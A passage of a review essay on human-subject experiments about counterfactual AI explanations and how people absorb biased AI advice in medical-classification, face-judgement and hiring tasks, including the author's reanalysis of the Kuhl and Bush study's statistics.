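Showing more counterfactuals may also help. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bove and colleagues on loan applications. People who explored several counterfactuals understood the model better and were more satisfied than people who saw one at a time.

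Kölmel and colleagues tested whether it helps to let people control how the software generates counterfactuals. In earlier comparisons, people with an interactive display had often also received more information than people with a static one. To avoid this, the researchers let all 64 participants, students in technical subjects, request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked during a 30-minute session. The data had six meaningless features, labelled A to F, and the students had to find out which of the first five determined F. The answer was A, B and C, while D and E were linked only to each other.

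One group used sliders to make the software more or less likely to change a feature, or to exclude that feature from the search. The software set the sliders at random for the second group and kept them fixed for the third.

| Measure (average) | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
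| Cases opened plus sets requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with control over the sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they learned no more, found the task harder and were more frustrated. They also left out a third of the features on average, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to keep the task manageable. The fixed group rated its understanding highest but did not score significantly better than the others. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people who have seen little may be especially prone to overestimating their understanding.

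With about 21 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from user control. The results are compatible with user control lowering scores on the ten-point test by about 1.2 points, raising them by about 0.6 points, or anything in between. The task was also easy enough that most students scored well without help.

### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and researchers usually skip them. Warren and colleagues cite a review in which only 21 per cent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user tests. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for human participants. They adapted five published studies, including SafeLimit, and gave them to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Mistral.

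The Widmark equation was probably in the models' training data. Kenny and colleagues therefore replaced it with an invented rule about unnamed features, showed the models labelled examples with counterfactual, causal or no explanations, and asked 300 questions per condition. They aimed to reproduce the order of the three human groups rather than their exact scores. Thirteen of the 14 models produced an order that correlated positively with the human one, and eight matched it exactly. Three conditions have six possible orders, so random answers would have produced about seven positive correlations and two or three exact matches.

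This is a good result for the models, but the human order is an uncertain standard. The difference between the counterfactual and causal groups was not significant in the original experiment (p = 0.245), and Celar and Byrne found no difference when people predicted the app's decisions. A model that reliably learns more from counterfactuals than from causal explanations may therefore differ from people in the respect that matters. Kenny and colleagues warn that rankings are unreliable when the human averages are close, and recommend language models as a complement to experiments with people. Their separate test of reliance did not include counterfactuals. They also tested only correct learning from explanations, not whether models misread them as people do.

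### When the prediction would change but the salary wouldn't

One such misreading is to mistake a counterfactual about a model for a fact about the world. This mistake could not show up with SafeLimit, because drinking more does raise blood alcohol, so whatever people learned about the app was also true of drinking. Most AI systems, however, learn which features occur together with an outcome, whether or not they cause it.

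Imagine 200 employees, of whom 100 earn at least £30,000 and 100 earn less. Twenty of the higher earners rent a penthouse, and only one of the lower earners does. Since 20 of the 21 people with penthouses are higher earners, a model could reasonably predict a high salary for anyone who rents one. Tom earns less than £30,000 and doesn't rent a penthouse. It may be quite true that the model would have predicted a higher salary for him if he had rented one. But if Tom now signs a lease, his employer will pay him what it paid him before, and the model will be wrong about him. In symbols,

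$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{does not imply} \quad Y_{x'} \neq Y_x$$

where $x$ is Tom's file as it stands, $x'$ is the file with a penthouse in it, and $f$ is the model's prediction. $Y_x$ is Tom's salary as things are, and $Y_{x'}$ is the salary he would have if he actually rented the penthouse.

What changes an AI's output is easier to confuse with what changes the real-world outcome when the output is itself a decision. If lower debt raises an applicant's score above the lender's threshold, she gets the loan, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether she also becomes more likely to repay it. Some of the heart specialists Haas and colleagues interviewed risked a similar confusion when they looked to counterfactuals for treatment ideas.

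Psychologists had reason to expect this mistake, because people use counterfactuals to decide what caused what. Byrne describes an experiment about a runner who narrowly loses a race after a painkiller makes her tired. Participants blamed the painkiller more if they knew of another without side effects, since they could easily imagine her taking it and winning. They blamed it less if the alternative would have made her just as tired.

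Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactuals about an AI have a similar effect. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about an AI. A second group heard that an AI used nine features to predict salaries and had predicted less than £30,000 for Tom. A third group also received, for each feature, a counterfactual in which the AI would have predicted £30,000 or more.

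Some of the features, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Others, such as a penthouse or expensive clothes, are more likely to result from a high salary. A third kind, such as an office plant or a smart watch, has little to do with salary. For each feature, participants answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was whether they would expect people with that feature to earn more, which measures how well they think it predicts salary. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary, which measures whether they think it is a cause.

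Counterfactuals affected only the second answer, the recommendations. Hearing about the AI and its prediction made people expect a stronger link between the features and salary, and adding counterfactuals did not strengthen that expectation significantly (p = 0.36). Recommendations were no higher in the group that heard only the prediction than in the group that heard nothing (p = 0.74), but they were clearly higher in the group with counterfactuals (p < 0.001). Counterfactuals made participants more willing to recommend renting a penthouse as a way to get a high salary, but did not make them consider penthouses a better sign of one.

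The effect was small, and people still gave low ratings to things like office plants. It was not statistically significant for advanced degrees or the choice between the public and private sectors, which most people already recommended. The effect is striking because the counterfactuals were carefully worded to describe what "the AI system would have predicted", not what Tom would have earned. Many explanations leave out the AI system, including those in SafeLimit, which described a person as over or under the limit without mentioning the app.

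Tešić and Hahn tried to correct the misreading in a second experiment with 271 people. Half received a notice headed "Important note". The version for the group with counterfactuals said that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations also described only correlations. The notice appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions.

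Without the notice, counterfactuals again raised the recommendations. With the notice, people who had seen counterfactuals made significantly weaker recommendations (p = 0.01), at about the level of those who had been given only the AI's prediction. The notice did not significantly change any other answer in any group, so it did not simply make everyone more cautious.

The notice may not have removed the whole misreading, however. In this larger experiment, hearing the prediction alone raised recommendations above those of people who had heard nothing about an AI (p = 0.02). The counterfactual group could therefore have kept some of the unjustified belief even after the notice brought its recommendations down to the prediction group's level. The conditions were also ideal for a notice, because participants read it minutes before they answered and had a reminder in between. Someone who uses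 the same software every day might soon stop reading the notice.

The experiments also don't show whether the effect is specific to counterfactuals. Participants who got no explanations had read that they didn't know how important each feature was to the AI. The others learned that every feature could change the prediction by itself, which would be odd in a real model and makes even an office plant look important. A feature attribution with a large value for the office plant might have had the same effect, but Tešić and Hahn did not test one.

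The researchers expect the effect to be at least as large in fields that people know little about. Their participants had their own ideas about what affects a salary and could resist the suggestion that Tom should buy a plant. Someone new to a job may have no such ideas about what makes a good employee or a reliable borrower, and a false belief picked up from an AI's explanations could keep influencing her decisions after she stops using the AI.

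## Medical classification: taking over an AI's bias without explanations

People can also carry an AI's mistakes into their later decisions when it gives no explanations. This effect is a necessary baseline for testing whether counterfactuals pass on a bias or counteract it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured it with an invented disease so that participants' prior knowledge could not affect the results.

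Participants saw pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for the disease, and one with more light cells was negative. The other half learned the reverse rule. After practising, participants classified a long series of samples with between 20 and 80 per cent dark cells.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw a simulated AI's recommendation, "positive" or "negative", in a label above each sample. In the first experiment, the AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples. Its ten errors came from calling every sample with 40 per cent dark cells positive.

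The mistake was visible on close inspection. The 84 students who worked alone misclassified an average of 0.7 of these ten samples, while the 85 who had the AI's help misclassified 2.2. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples.

### After the AI is gone

This first experiment shows that people followed bad advice, but not that the advice changed their judgment. A participant who answers "positive" when the AI's label is "positive" may have stopped looking at the samples, or may have disagreed but deferred to the AI. Either way, she might classify the next sample correctly without the label. Testing this requires removing the AI and showing her more samples of the same kind.

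If doctors merely follow a biased AI, a hospital can solve the problem by correcting the software, but if their own judgment has shifted, they will keep making the same errors after the correction, including with patients the AI never assessed.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone classified another 25 without it. In the first phase, people with the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the critical samples, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. In the second phase, the figures were 18 and 5 per cent. The gap fell from 29 to 13 percentage points, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained after people stopped using it.

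In the third experiment, with 197 people, almost all of the AI's effect on errors remained after people stopped using it. One group classified 40 samples with the AI and then another 40 alone. Its error rate on the critical samples was 37 per cent with the AI and 33 per cent afterwards. The other group worked alone first, with an error rate of 7 per cent, which rose to 37 per cent with the AI. Vicente and Matute had expected doing the task alone first to protect people, but it did not.

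Participants also showed the bias on samples for which the AI had never given advice. In the phases without the AI, they saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gives no answer. In the second experiment, people who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In the third, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

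Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new criterion from it. The researchers point out that a lapse of attention should fade as people keep working alone, and it would not explain the spread to ambiguous samples.

A more precise version of the second explanation is that participants picked up a lower threshold from the AI. The AI's answers are exactly those of someone who calls a sample positive if at least 40 per cent of its cells are dark. A person using this threshold would repeat the AI's errors, call evenly split samples positive and classify everything else correctly, which matches the overall pattern. Probably only some participants adopted it. Individual error rates varied widely around the average of 35 per cent, which suggests that some people mostly followed the AI and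 others hardly ever did.

There are signs that doctors can also be influenced by an AI's bias, although the participants here were students and online volunteers classifying coloured dots. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. They also mention a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions.

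### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three more experiments with the same task, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026). In the first, one group read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17 per cent. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but did the task without the AI.

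| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors on critical samples with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | none | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

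Informed participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but the statistical support is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, emphasising the risk of error reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the acquisition of bias more than emphasising accuracy did. In the first experiment, however, the "20% wrong" group differed significantly only from the group without information, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI. It never differed significantly from the "80% correct" group, so the experiment does not show that the framing matters. After the AI was removed, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.129).

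The general warning clearly worked in the second experiment (p = 0.005). In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was present. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that it reduced the bias afterwards, because the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the control group, which never had the AI, while the warned group did not. This argument is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The difference between the warned and control groups was also non-significant only because of a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, the p-value would have been about 0.04.

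The last two experiments used the same warning, so pooling them gives a better estimate of its effect. After the AI was gone, warned participants' error rates were 14 and 9 points lower than those of unwarned participants. The average difference is about 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 (a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, not reported by Vicente and Matute). A warning therefore probably reduces the persistence of an AI's errors, but it doesn't eliminate it. None of the three experiments found that information about errors stopped the bias from spreading to evenly split samples.

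These experiments also could not detect the main drawback of a warning, that people might reject good advice. When the AI was right, participants could easily see the correct answer for themselves, so even someone who distrusted it completely would rarely have gone wrong. With a harder task, a warning could well cause under-reliance. Vicente and Matute cite a finding by Gaba and colleagues that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

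### How a small bias grows

In the tissue task, the experimenters had built a conspicuous error into the AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started instead from a slight bias that people already had. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

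Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. It amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a network cannot find a reliable pattern in the faces, it can still improve its predictions by guessing the more common answer. The researchers checked this by training the network on two other sets of labels with the same 3-point bias. The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were random.

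New participants then worked with the biased network. They judged each set of faces themselves, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answer to each set shows whether they had learned the network's bias. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50 per cent before they worked with the network to 61 per cent by the last block.

When participants instead saw other people's answers, their own first answers hardly changed. This was partly because the other people's answers were less biased and partly because participants believed they came from people. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the same human answers came from an AI, the share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49 to 55 per cent.

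Similar learning occurred in a task with moving dots, where people also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. But an accurate algorithm improved their own estimates about as much as the biased one skewed them. People usually have no independent way to tell whether an AI is accurate, so learning from it is not necessarily careless.

In a further experiment, on social bias, participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. In between, they looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 per cent, while in a control group that saw abstract patterns it went from 28 to 27 per cent. Participants made the second set of choices after the pictures were gone,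 so their own judgment had changed, at least for a few minutes. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the change lasted.

### Recruitment

Recruitment differs from the tissue task because there is often no single right answer. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five male job applicants to interview. Four applicants were qualified and had equally good work histories; two of them were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so a sensible choice always included two applicants from one group and one from the other.

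Without an AI, participants favoured white applicants for high-status jobs 49 per cent of the time. They did so 90 per cent of the time when a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants, and 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only the other applicants. When the AI's bias was less extreme, modelled on that of real language models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly.

These figures are much higher than the error rates in the tissue task, perhaps because following the AI cost participants nothing. When four applicants are equally good, a recommendation is a convenient tie-breaker. The experiment also cannot show whether anyone's judgment changed, because the round without the AI always came first. The 90 per cent measures how far people followed the advice while they had it. (The AI gave no reasons for its recommendations, whereas Kuhl and Bush tested a biased hiring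 AI both with and without counterfactual explanations.)

Professional recruiters produced a very different result. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters first see an AI-recommended list of candidates, which they can check or skip before searching the database themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared the share of qualified women who were among the candidates with the share of qualified men. If 10 per cent of the qualified women and 12 per cent of the qualified men make a list, the ratio is 0.83. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

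By this standard, the AI's own lists were the least fair, recruiters working alone did better, and recruiters who checked the AI's list before searching did best. This apparent opposite of bias uptake may reflect which vacancies they used the AI for. Recruiters decided for themselves when to check the list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, and those vacancies may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the gender balance. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so a recruiter there can hardly adopt a preference for men as such, but could still pick up a preference for CV features that are more common among men.

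### Noticing that an AI is biased

Wilson said that people were willing to go along with a biased AI unless the bias was obvious, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Some of her data support this. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, an extreme bias in line with common stereotypes changed choices by only 4 points on average, but an equally extreme bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49. Bias that follows stereotypes is easier to recognise as prejudice. But each participant saw only one extremely biased set of recommendations, which is hardly enough to reveal a pattern.

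When participants did the tissue task in Vicente and Matute's third experiment of 2023, 81 per cent said they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice, yet many still relied on it. In the first of the warning experiments, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22 per cent on average, which was closer to the truth than the estimates of either informed group. But an overall error rate doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and this group accepted the most errors.

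People follow a biased AI's advice, and some go on repeating its errors shortly afterwards, even in a task they can do almost perfectly alone. This is well established, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Between 2023 and 2026, in nearly identical versions of the tissue task, unwarned participants' error rates on the critical samples ranged from 18 to 33 per cent after the AI was removed. These errors were all measured in the same session in which people used the AI, so the results cannot show whether the errors would persist the next day.

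## Hiring: a biased AI with and without counterfactual explanations

Vicente and Matute's AI gave no reasons for its recommendations, so their experiments don't show whether explanations would have made people more or less likely to adopt its bias. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested this with a biased hiring assistant, either with or without counterfactual explanations. They thought a logical-sounding explanation might make a biased recommendation easier to accept, or might lead people to examine it more critically.

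Online participants acted as hiring managers at a large company. They saw two candidates at a time and chose one. Each candidate had a photograph and scores from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education. Only the photograph indicated gender. Kuhl and Bush made the photographs with an image generator and attached them to the scores at random, so men and women were equally qualified on average.

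Everyone made 60 choices: 20 alone, 20 with the AI's recommendations, and 20 alone again. No candidate appeared twice. In each phase, 14 pairs consisted of a man and a woman, and the other six were two men or two women.

The "AI" was a short script. In same-gender pairs, it recommended the candidate with the higher total score. In mixed-gender pairs, it always recommended the woman to two of the four groups and the man to the other two. For each direction of bias, one group saw only the recommendation and the other also saw a counterfactual.

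### An example pair

Suppose a participant sees these two candidates (an invented example):

| | Experience | References | Soft skills | Education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (woman) | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Candidate B (man) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 27 |

The AI that favours women recommends A, and might add that it would have recommended B if his soft skills score had been higher. The AI that favours men recommends B, and might add that it would have recommended A if her education score had been higher. The script generated each counterfactual by picking one score on which the rejected candidate was behind. The counterfactuals didn't include how much higher the score needed to be, so they contained less information than those in the stroke or house-price experiments.

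To measure whether people's own preferences changed, Kuhl and Bush compared the two phases without the AI:

$$\text{bias shift} = \text{male bias}_{\text{phase 3}} - \text{male bias}_{\text{phase 1}}$$

They counted only pairs with equal total scores, like the one above, because choosing a man with a higher total might reflect his qualifications rather than his gender. Suppose a participant saw two tied mixed pairs in each phase, and we measure male bias as the share in which she chose the man. If she chose one man in the first phase and two in the third, her male bias rose from 0.5 to 1.0, a bias shift of +0.5. This shift would be bias uptake if the AI had favoured men and bias reversal if it had favoured women.

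### While people had the AI

When the candidates were comparable, participants followed the AI's recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, with group averages between 63 and 75 per cent. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time, averaged across the AI that favoured women and the AI that favoured men, because any preference for women would raise agreement with the first and lower agreement with the second by the same amount. The AI therefore clearly influenced participants, though less than in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where participants' choices matched an extreme racial bias about 90 per cent of the time.

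Counterfactuals did not significantly change agreement (p = 0.123), but this is weak evidence that they had no effect. The test's degrees of freedom, F(1, 202), imply that it included 206 people. If each person contributed only one or two tied pairs, the test would have missed a 10-point difference more than half the time.

Trust did not differ significantly either (p = 0.382). Participants answered nine questions about the assistant after making 20 further decisions without it, so the scores may not reflect what they thought while using it.

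Only eight of 294 people described any systematic bias when Kuhl and Bush asked, in an optional question, whether they had noticed anything about the AI tool. About 65 per cent made a substantive comment. Another 77 people gave general assessments, for example that the AI was good, confusing or illogical. Fifty-one tried to work out its rule, and guessed that it gave extra weight to education or soft skills, or that it preferred the candidate on the left.

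The count of eight people out of 294 who noticed the bias is probably too low, because people don't always write down what they suspect, particularly on a topic as awkward as gender. Asking directly whether the AI had favoured men or women would have identified more of them, but it would also have suggested the idea to some people. Still, explicit awareness can hardly explain what happened later in the groups with explanations, because even if all eight people had been in those groups, they would have made up only 5 per cent of the participants there.

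Other kinds of explanation can also fail to reveal bias. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues asked 40 people to compare heatmaps from fair and biased face-recognition models. The researchers had trained the biased models on data that showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. The heatmaps did not reliably reveal the difference between the fair and biased models.

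After each of the three phases, participants also rated their confidence in their decisions on a five-point scale. How confidence changed across the phases depended on which gender the AI favoured (p = 0.015). Kuhl and Bush report that it varied only among people whose AI favoured men, and suggest that existing social expectations about gender might play a role. The difference between the two groups was one of seven effects they tested in the same statistical model, and the chance that at least one of the seven would reach p = 0.015 by luck is about 10 per cent. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to confidence, either overall or in any one phase.

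### After the AI was gone

The main result concerns the last 20 choices. The table shows which direction each group's average moved between the first and third phases, and how many people remained at each stage of the analysis.

| AI favoured | Counterfactuals | Recruited | Passed quality checks | In the bias-shift analysis | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | no | 91 | 73 | 31 | towards women |
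| men | no | 91 | 69 | 31 | towards men |
| women | yes | 90 | 70 | 31 | towards men |
| men | yes | 91 | 82 | 37 | towards women |

Without explanations, people moved towards the gender the AI had favoured, much as Vicente and Matute's participants had adopted their AI's errors. With counterfactual explanations, people moved towards the gender the AI had disfavoured. The interaction between the direction of the AI's bias and the presence of explanations was significant (F(1, 126) = 9.343, p = 0.003).

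Kuhl and Bush had not predicted this reversal, which is a reason to want a replication before relying on it. They had hypothesised that people would move towards the gender the AI favoured whether or not it gave explanations. In that case, people whose AI favoured men would have differed overall from people whose AI favoured women, but there was no significant difference (p = 0.378).

The interaction is still hard to dismiss as a chance result of running many tests. The four analyses of agreement, bias shift, trust and confidence contain 16 tests, and the interaction's p-value stays just below 0.05 even after the strictest common correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

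### One or two choices per person

The more serious problem is how few decisions the bias-shift score contains. Kuhl and Bush do not say how many tied pairs each participant saw, but it is possible to estimate the number. The differences between the candidates' total scores had an average close to 0 and a standard deviation of 5.01. If they roughly followed a bell curve, the probability of an exact tie was

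$$\frac{1}{5.01\,\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.08$$

With 14 mixed pairs per phase, each person should see an average of about 1.1 tied pairs per phase. The probability of seeing at least one in a phase is $1 - 0.92^{14} \approx 0.69$, and the probability of seeing at least one in both the first and third phases is $0.69^2 \approx 0.47$. About 140 of the 294 people who passed the quality checks should therefore have been usable for the bias-shift analysis, which is close to the actual number of 130. By the same reasoning, about 202 people should have seen a tied pair while they had the AI, which is close to the 206 included in the agreement test.

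People in the bias-shift analysis would then have had about 1.6 tied pairs in each phase, so for most of them "male bias" was measured from only one or two choices. Someone with one tied pair before the AI and one after it can only have a shift of −1, 0 or +1, and would often get −1 or +1 even with no gender preference.

If people chose between tied candidates more or less at random, a group's average shift would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The reported interaction would then mean that the four groups shifted by about 16 points on average, in the directions given in the table. An effect that large would matter a great deal in real hiring, but the estimate is very imprecise.

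The researchers' power analysis called for 352 participants, which would have given a 95 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. With 130, the chance of detecting an interaction of that size was only about 20 per cent. The observed effect was about medium by the usual convention, but this doesn't show that the sample was big enough, because small samples tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. Under the same assumption about random choices, a "small" effect in this experiment would be an average shift of about 6 points, and an average shift below about 11 points could not have been significant. If the true effect was small, the experiment could have detected it only by overestimating it by 70 per cent or more.

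### Bias reversal, or only less uptake

According to the abstract, people's later decisions aligned with the AI's bias when they had seen no explanations and reversed the bias when they had seen explanations. Kuhl and Bush did not test either claim separately. Their interaction test shows only that the AI's bias had a different effect with counterfactuals than without. The test would also be significant if people without explanations had strongly adopted the bias and people with counterfactuals had not changed at all.

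The published F values make it possible to go a little further. Let $t_U$ be the test statistic for bias uptake without explanations, which compares the shift after an AI that favoured men with the shift after an AI that favoured women. Let $t_R$ be the statistic for the opposite difference in the groups with counterfactuals, so that a positive value means bias reversal. If the four groups were about equally large, then

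$$\frac{t_U + t_R}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{9.343} \approx 3.06 \qquad\qquad \frac{|t_U - t_R|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{0.782} \approx 0.88$$

The first equation comes from the interaction and the second from the overall difference between the two directions of bias. Solving them gives about 2.8 for one statistic and 1.5 for the other, with p-values of roughly 0.006 and 0.13. So only one of the two claims is statistically significant, and it is impossible to tell which from the F values.

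If only uptake is significant, the experiment agrees with Vicente and Matute's findings, and the counterfactuals may have prevented uptake. That would be good for employers, because explanations would protect recruiters' judgment without pushing it the other way. If only reversal is significant, counterfactuals did push people away from the AI's preference, and the evidence for uptake must come mainly from other experiments. I expect most readers would find prevention more believable than reversal before seeing these data, because it requires only that explanations weaken an effect that earlier experiments had found.

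Even a significant shift away from the gender the AI favoured would not show that people ended up biased against that gender, because the score measures only how much their choices changed. Suppose participants initially chose the man in 40 per cent of tied pairs, and in 50 per cent after using an AI that favoured women. This would count as bias reversal, yet their decisions would have become more equal. Kuhl and Bush worry that explanations replace one bias with another. Checking whether that happened would require each group's actual preferences in the first and third phases.

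### How comparable the groups were

About half of the random noise in the bias-shift score comes from the first phase, before participants saw the AI. If one group happened to choose more men in its first few tied pairs, its average would probably fall later whatever the AI did. The four groups did not differ significantly in age or gender, but the paper does not compare their initial preferences for men or women. If the groups that later shifted more toward men had started out choosing fewer men, chance differences at the start could explain much of the interaction.

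The recruitment procedure makes this check more important. Kuhl and Bush describe the experiment as randomized, but they recruited the groups in stages and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier run. If each run filled one condition, as seems likely, the groups could differ in whatever varied between runs, such as the time of day or who was online. The researchers did balance every group by gender and ethnicity.

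The quality checks may have introduced another difference. They removed 69 people, 52 of them for contradictory answers about whether the assistant could do the task worse than a novice and whether it could do it better. But someone who thinks the assistant is about as good as a novice can reasonably reject both. People answered these questions about the AI after the experiment, so the explanations could have influenced who was excluded. Among people whose AI favoured men, the checks removed 22 of 91 without counterfactuals and 9 of 91 with them. Across all four groups, the difference in exclusions falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.07, calculated from the published counts).

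No group worked with an unbiased AI or without any AI. This is less of a problem for the interaction than for the results of individual groups. If everyone gradually came to choose more women, perhaps because they guessed what the study was about, the drift would affect all four groups and cancel out when we compare them. But without a control group, we don't know what shift to expect within a group just from making 60 hiring decisions in a row, so zero may not be the right baseline.

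Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment included a neutral AI, and participants who worked with it chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. A neutral AI that gave counterfactual explanations would have been especially useful in Kuhl and Bush's experiment, because it would have shown whether reading them changes people's preferences even when the AI has no bias to adopt or resist.

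### The explanations were false

In mixed pairs, the counterfactuals misrepresented how the AI reached its recommendation. In the example, the explanation given for the AI that favours women is that it would have recommended candidate B if his soft skills had been higher. But the script would still have recommended A even if B had scored 10 in every category. A truthful explanation would have been that the AI would have recommended B if the candidates' genders had been swapped.

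The explanations could be true only in the six same-gender pairs, where the AI did decide by total score. Even there, raising a single score would not always have been enough. For example, a candidate who was 9 points behind overall and had an 8 for education would still have lost with the maximum education score of 10.

Kuhl and Bush scripted the assistant so that they could control its recommendations exactly and isolate the effect of the explanations. The design achieves this, since people with and without counterfactuals faced the same biased rule. But it limits what we can conclude from the result about faithful explanations.

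A real search for counterfactuals would have given different results with this AI. If the software could change only qualifications, it would have found no counterfactual for any mixed pair, a strong hint that something was wrong. If it could also change gender, gender would have appeared repeatedly in the explanations. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) argues that counterfactuals can uncover discrimination when a sensitive feature such as gender keeps appearing in them. However, most biased systems are less extreme than the scripted AI, and a true counterfactual can hide a smaller penalty, as in the earlier lending example.

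The explanations contained no accurate information about the AI's bias, so such information can't be what moved people away from the AI's preference. The explanations pointed to qualifications rather than gender, which may be why some participants thought the AI was giving extra weight to education or soft skills. However, people without explanations could have formed the same theory from the scores.

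The false explanations may have made people suspicious in a way that true ones would not have. The AI ignored qualifications in mixed pairs, and the totals often differed by several points, so it must have recommended the weaker candidate in about six of the 14. If candidate B was 8 points ahead overall and the AI said it would have chosen him if his education had been higher, a participant might well have found this a weak reason. Without the explanation, she could have assumed that the AI had a better one. The reasons were also inconsistent, since the AI might cite education in one pair and then recommend someone with a much worse education in the next.

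If this is what happened, the result would not apply to a hiring tool with faithful counterfactuals and a milder bias, because that tool's explanations would make more sense. It might apply to a tool that invents plausible justifications after the fact. The experiment cannot test this, because nobody saw true counterfactuals about the same AI.

The study also cannot show that the effect depends on counterfactuals in particular. The explanations gave no target value, so participants learned little more than that the rejected candidate was behind on one score. A sentence such as "I recommend A because of her soft skills" would have conveyed almost the same information, and participants who read such sentences might have shifted in the same way. Kuhl and Bush acknowledge that they did not explore the mechanism. They suggest psychological reactance, in which people reject the AI's preferences,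 but none of their measures tests for it.

Software that gives reviewers more truthful information already exists. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that checks individual decisions for the influence of protected attributes such as gender. The method reports the bias in score points, flags decisions that those attributes changed, and explains why. In two real datasets, it detected biased decisions far better than flagging members of the disadvantaged group did. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether the explanations change human reviewers' decisions.

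### What the existing data could still show

Kuhl and Bush have published their data, and a reanalysis could answer some of these questions without any new participants. The 294 people who passed the quality checks made about 8,200 choices between a man and a woman in the two phases without the AI. By the estimate above, the bias-shift analysis used only about 420 of them. An analyst could include the rest by accounting for the candidates' scores instead of requiring a tie:

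$$\log\frac{P(\text{man chosen})}{P(\text{woman chosen})} = a_i + b\,(s_m - s_w) + c_g\,T$$

Here $a_i$ is participant $i$'s initial preference for men, $s_m$ and $s_w$ are the total scores of the man and the woman, and $b$ is the weight people give to the difference between those scores. $T$ is 0 in the first phase and 1 in the third, so $c_g$ is the shift in group $g$ after using the AI. Pairs with a very large gap would add little information, because almost everyone picks the stronger candidate. But about half of all pairs were probably no more than 3 points apart, which would give each person around seven informative choices per phase instead of one or two.

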